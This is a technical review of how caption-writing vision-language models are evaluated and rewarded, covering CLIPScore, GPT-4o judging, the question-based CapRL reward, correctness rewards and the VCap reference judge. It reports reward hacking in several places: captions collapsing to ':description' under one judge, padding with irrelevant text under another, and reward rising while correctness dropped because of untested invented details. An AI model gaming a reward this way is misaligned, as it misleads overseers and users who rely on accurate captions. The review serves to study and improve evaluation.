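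CLIPScore doesn't need a reference caption. A model called CLIP turns the image and the caption into two lists of numbers, and the score is their similarity. According to *SPECS* (2025), this works poorly for long captions because CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens and is poor at combining concepts. For example, it may hardly distinguish a red frisbee and a blue umbrella from a blue frisbee and a red umbrella.

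A third option is to have a language model score the caption. The model can process the whole caption and the image, but the score then depends on how accurately it interprets the image and which kinds of captions it tends to score highly.

*VELA* (Matsuda, Wada and colleagues, 2025) compared these three kinds of measure with human ratings of captions that average more than 100 words. The 32,246 ratings came from 1,020 people, who scored how thoroughly a caption covers the image and how free it is of errors such as wrong objects or colours. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with those ratings on two test sets, A and B. A correlation of 100 means that a measure orders the captions exactly as the raters do, and 0 means there is no relation.

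| Measure | Completeness, A | Completeness, B | Truth, A | Truth, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 28.6 | 32.0 | 2.4 | −10.1 |
| CIDEr | −7.0 | 4.0 | 6.7 | −3.4 |
| CLIPScore | 24.5 | 27.3 | 18.6 | 22.5 |
| CLIPScore, averaged over sentences | −8.6 | 12.8 | 11.5 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 54.1 | 43.6 | 36.8 | 37.3 |
| VELA | 56.4 | 54.0 | 40.0 | 52.3 |
| Individual people | 56.1 | 48.9 | 46.6 | 52.6 |

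BLEU and CIDEr scores have almost no relation to whether a caption is true. Scoring each sentence separately avoids CLIPScore's 77-token limit, but the average score doesn't rise when a caption adds another true sentence, which may be why CLIPScore tracks completeness so badly.

GPT-4o is close to human level at judging whether captions are complete, but clearly worse than humans at judging whether they are true. One caption described a courtyard with a bench and two parked cars that weren't in the image. Human raters gave it 0.47 for truth, while GPT-4o gave it 0.9. VELA, a measure the researchers trained on human ratings of this kind, does better, but it may partly have learned the habits of these particular raters. The human results come from only three people per test set, and their modest correlations show how noisy the ratings are.

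Caption measures look better in earlier validation studies, but *Rigel* (2026) notes that most standard benchmarks contain mainly short captions. Four benchmarks that Matsuda and colleagues list have captions averaging 9 to 13 words. *BEiTScore* (2026) adds that these benchmarks mostly test whether a caption fits the image as a whole, and describes them as insufficient on their own.

### Asking questions about the caption

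The remaining approach is to have a text-only model answer questions about the image from the caption. The most thorough version is the benchmark in *CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which has an average of 74 questions on each of 346 images. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote the questions, and three people spent about 200 hours checking them, or roughly 28 seconds per question. The text-only model, Qwen3-32B, can answer that the caption doesn't contain the information.

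The reader attempted 73.7% of the questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro's captions, 50.5% with GPT-5.5's, and 36.4% with GPT-4o's. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was between 92.7% and 94.5% for all 13 models in the study, so the ranking mostly reflects how much each model's captions cover.

Some of that is a matter of style. The prompt asked only for a detailed description, and Gemini wrote 561 tokens on average while GPT-5.5 wrote 222. Gemini may also have had an advantage because it helped write the questions.

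The captions may not be equally truthful even though accuracy on attempted questions was similar. The questions are based on things that are in the image, so an invented object, such as a lighthouse, affects the score only if it misleads the reader about something real. Huang and colleagues make this criticism of sparser benchmarks, where a caption can pass every question and still be wrong about facts the questions don't cover. Adding questions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

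### How CapRL computes its reward

CapRL turns this kind of test into a training signal. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which writes a group of captions for each image, and uses GRPO to reinforce the better ones. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reads each caption and answers N multiple-choice questions, drawn at random from those written for the image. The options appear in a new random order each time. The reward for a caption c is the reader's accuracy:

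R(c) = (1/N) · Σ r(k), summed over k = 1 to N

where r(k) is 1 if the k-th answer is right and 0 otherwise. If the reader gets three of four questions right, the caption earns 0.75. The shuffling matters because a small reader may favour, say, the first option whatever the caption says. With a single draw per caption, the trained model averaged 47.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 48.4 with four draws. Eight draws brought no further gain.

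Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the questions, and a filter removed those that don't need the image. It keeps a question q with answer a only if

M(q, image) = a and M(q) ≠ a

where M is a vision-language model. "What colour is a ripe banana?" fails this test because M can answer it unaided. About 75,000 images and their questions remained.

The filter uses Qwen2.5-VL-3B as M, the same model that CapRL then trains, so it keeps only questions that the model could already answer when asked directly. Training on these questions teaches the model to mention what it can already see, but doesn't directly reward details it couldn't read. Xing and colleagues likewise describe the gains as unlocking the model's existing potential. A wrong answer also passes the filter if the 72B and 3B models misread an image in the same way.

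CapRL needs only a few questions per image. In a smaller experiment with 20,000 images, one question each raised the average from 40.6 to 48.0, and two or three raised it to 48.5. A few are probably enough because the model writes each caption without seeing the questions, so it has to include many details in case one is asked about.

### A perfect score for a caption with four inventions

Suppose the three questions for the beach photo are where the scene takes place, what colour the frisbee is and how many people are watching. The example caption answers all three, so it earns 1.0 even though it invents the lighthouse, the sailboat, the umbrella and the sign. A caption with the same three facts and no inventions also earns 1.0, so GRPO does not favour it over the first.

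The reward can even favour guessing. Suppose a question about the dog's collar has four options, and the reader picks at random when the caption doesn't mention the collar. Leaving the collar out then earns 0.25 on average. If the model is only 40% sure that the collar is blue, saying so earns 0.40 on average. Under these assumptions, stating any detail with more than a 25% chance of being right raises the average reward, even though many such details will be false.

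This incentive would be weaker if the reader could decline to answer for zero points and lost one point for a wrong answer. Guessing would then raise the expected score only when the guess was more likely right than wrong. This rule still wouldn't penalise claims in the caption that the questions don't test.

### Two judges that failed as rewards

Xing and colleagues compared their reward with two others that each used a 3B vision-language model to judge the caption. They tested the results with Prism, a framework in which a captioner describes an image and a text-only model answers benchmark questions from the description.

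| Captioner | Prism average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, no further training | 39.9 |
| Trained with UnifiedReward as the judge | 38.4 |
| Trained with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge | 42.5 |
| CapRL | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, no further training | 48.3 |

UnifiedReward was trained on data for image generators, which typically has short captions, and it gave short captions higher scores. The captions shrank throughout training until the captioning model wrote only ":description". Its score of 54.9 on the chart benchmark ChartQA is hard to explain if the reader had no description, so the Prism figures probably come from a version before the final collapse.

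Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the opposite bias. It favoured long captions, and the model being trained learned to write long passages unrelated to the image. The Prism average still rose by 2.6 points, so Prism doesn't seem to penalise irrelevant text much.

Xing and colleagues conclude that rewards from such judges are "fundamentally unreliable", but two small judges are thin evidence for that. In *CapRL++*, a follow-up on video captions, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen3-VL judge raised the Prism average from 41.2 to 44.7. The question-based reward raised it to 47.5, so the judge produced a bit more than half of that gain.

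### How separate Prism is from the reward

The Prism test scores captions in nearly the same way as CapRL's training. In both, a small text-only model answers questions from the caption, and the score is its accuracy. The Prism questions come from existing benchmarks, so CapRL didn't simply train on the test, but the model answering them is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model that supplied the training reward. A caption style that suits the Qwen model would therefore raise both scores, and neither score falls when a caption includes an invented detail that no question covers.

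Results in *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) show that Prism can miss large differences in the factual accuracy of captions. CapRL averaged 66.56 on four Prism benchmarks, and the paper's own captioner averaged 66.58. On CapMAS, which also checks captions for factual errors, CapRL scored 63.8 for factuality and the paper's captioner scored 86.4.

That comparison doesn't show that CapRL's reward made captions less truthful, because the two captioners started from different models. Two other studies compare CapRL with its own starting point:

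| Study | Completeness before and after | Truth before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 45.8 → 51.1 | 67.8 → 66.9 |
| Yang and colleagues | 59.3 → 73.7 | 79.3 → 80.5 |

Tang and colleagues found that the share of true claims fell by less than one point, though they describe this as a significant increase in hallucination. The other study found a small rise in that share. Most likely, CapRL made captions much more complete and left the share of true claims about the same. A longer caption with the same share of errors still contains more of them. If a caption grows from 20 claims to 40 and a third are false, false claims rise from about 7 to 13.

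Longer training may do more harm. Tang and colleagues show a training run in which the reward kept rising in the later stages while correctness dropped markedly. They suggest that the model was adding details that none of the questions tested.

### Evidence from training on the captions

Xing and colleagues also trained other vision-language models on CapRL's captions. This is better evidence because those models take the images as input, and no text-only reader is involved.

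To rule out an advantage from better images, CapRL recaptioned two existing collections of about a million images each, ShareGPT4V and DenseFusion. A model based on Qwen2.5-3B averaged 56.7 on 12 benchmarks with the original ShareGPT4V captions and 58.7 with CapRL's. For DenseFusion, the average rose from 57.1 to 59.9.

The gains varied widely between benchmarks. The new ShareGPT4V captions added 6.0 points on InfoVQA, a set of questions about infographics, but only 0.3 on GQA, a set of questions about photos. The main experiments also include no comparison with captions from the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so some of the improvement may come from a good starting model rather than the reward.

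A caption can be useful for training even if parts of it are wrong. If it correctly transcribes a page of text but invents a logo in the corner, the transcription may help far more than the logo hurts. But for someone who relies on the caption because they can't see the image, the invented logo is still an error.

### Paying for truth separately

Tang and colleagues add a second reward for correctness. Their method splits a caption into individual claims, and a vision-language model compares each claim with the image and rates it from 0 to 1. The total is

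R = α · completeness + (1 − α) · correctness

where completeness is the share of questions that a reader can answer from the caption. They set α to 0.05, because false claims are rare enough that the correctness reward otherwise has little influence. If the judge checked all seven claims in the beach caption without error, the total would be 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 3/7 = 0.46. The same caption without the inventions would get 1.0.

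The method checks at most five claims per caption, so most of a long caption can go unchecked. The judge is Qwen3-VL-2B, the same model that Tang and colleagues train. When the trained model misreads an image, the judge may well misread it in the same way and approve the resulting claim.

The two rewards work better together than alone. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, training for correctness alone raised the correctness score from 82.3 to 83.6. But completeness fell from 50.2 to 40.5, presumably because the model avoided mistakes by saying less. With both rewards, correctness was 83.1 and completeness was 55.3. Across all the benchmarks, completeness rose by 2.75 points and correctness by only 0.38. The correctness test, like the correctness reward, splits captions into claims for a model to check, so it has the same weakness as Prism.

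### Limits on length

CapRL++ extends the original method to video. It uses questions from several models, including Gemini 3 Flash, to reduce the bias of any one model, and it adds a reward for brevity. Without that reward, captions grew during training until more than 30% of responses hit the length limit. A longer caption answers more questions, even if much of it is repetition. The brevity reward starts to fall at 2,048 tokens and reaches zero at 3,072. This curbs extreme length, but a caption within those limits can still contain many false details.

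The video captions show a clearer trade-off than the image captions. On the objects part of the benchmark CaReBench, recall (the share of reference details that the caption mentions) rose from 29.9% to 54.8%, while precision (the share of the caption's details that match the reference) fell from 80.3% to 70.6%. Yang and colleagues say that many of the unmatched details are true but missing from the references, while some are errors, and comparison with a reference can't separate the two. For another benchmark, Dream-1K, they replaced the reference captions with denser ones by Gemini 3 Flash. That model had also written training questions, so this test isn't fully separate from the reward either.

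### A reference caption as a list of things to check

VCap gives a judge the image, the new caption and a reference caption. The untrained captioner writes the references for the first round of training, and the captioner from that round writes them for the second. The judge looks for facts that the new caption leaves out and for contradictions between the two captions, then checks each one against the image. If the reference is wrong, the judge follows the image. It scores correctness, completeness and text quality separately, weighted 5, 4 and 1.

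Lu and colleagues argue that even a weak reference is useful because it acts as a random sample of facts to check. In their model, an image has N facts, the reference covers m of them, and an invented claim is caught if it concerns one of those m. The chance that all of e invented claims escape is

(N − m choose e) / (N choose e)

With 50 facts and four inventions, this is 12% if the reference covers 20 facts and 65% if it covers only five.

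The model assumes that each invention concerns a real fact in the image, which fits a wrong colour better than an extra object. A reference caption seldom mentions that there is no lighthouse, so an invented one doesn't contradict it. The judge may still catch the lighthouse, because it is also instructed to look for objects that aren't in the image, but this depends on how well the judge can see the image rather than on the formula.

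The results support rewarding factual correctness directly. After two rounds of training, factuality on CapMAS rose from 76.3 to 86.4 and coverage from 71.3 to 74.2. When Lu and colleagues removed the correctness score from the first round, factuality ended at 76.0, about where it started, while coverage still improved.

They also had people check individual claims about captions from five models on 500 images. For each pair of captions, a large Qwen model listed possible omissions and false claims, an automatic filter removed obvious mistakes, and annotators judged the rest.

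| Captioner | Confirmed omissions | Confirmed false claims | Average words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCap | 4,137 | 494 | 1,511 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 4,289 | 442 | 497 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6,964 | 576 | 446 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7,997 | 996 | 372 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9,749 | 593 | 351 |

VCap's captions have about one confirmed false claim per image, which is impressive for their length. But a person checked only the claims that the Qwen model had flagged, so the table leaves out any errors the model missed. VCap's captions are more likely to contain such errors because they are three or four times as long as the others. The model's flags were also unreliable, since only 44% of them survived the filter and the human check. Neither count reflects that few readers would want 1,500 words about a photo.

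The reward agreed with the human ranking on 61.1% of caption pairs. Lu and colleagues compare this with a chance rate of 50%, but they count ties as agreement, so the true chance rate would be somewhat higher.

### What an independent measure would need

The models that write the questions, read the captions and judge the claims should come from families that had no part in the training. CapProbe comes fairly close to this for CapRL, since Gemini and GPT wrote its questions and people checked them. Its reader is another Qwen model, which is easy to replace. Running the test with two or three unrelated readers would show whether a captioner's lead depends on a particular reader.

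Whoever writes the test questions shouldn't know what the reward questions cover or which captions will be tested. Some questions should concern plausible things that aren't in the image, such as a lighthouse in a beach photo. Otherwise the test measures what a caption includes but detects few invented details. A test of relevance also needs a stated purpose for the captions, because a search index and a person who wants to know what is in a photo need captions of different lengths.

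To measure how many claims are true, people should check a random sample of all claims, not only those a model flags. At CapProbe's pace of 28 seconds per item, checking 500 claims from each of two captioners would take only about eight hours. If about a third of the claims were false, as in Tang and colleagues' scores, the measured difference between the captioners would be accurate to within about 6 points, which is enough to detect a ten-point fall like the one in precision on video. Measuring the difference to within one point, as needed to settle the disagreement over CapRL's image captions, would take about 17,000 claims per captioner and 260 hours in total.
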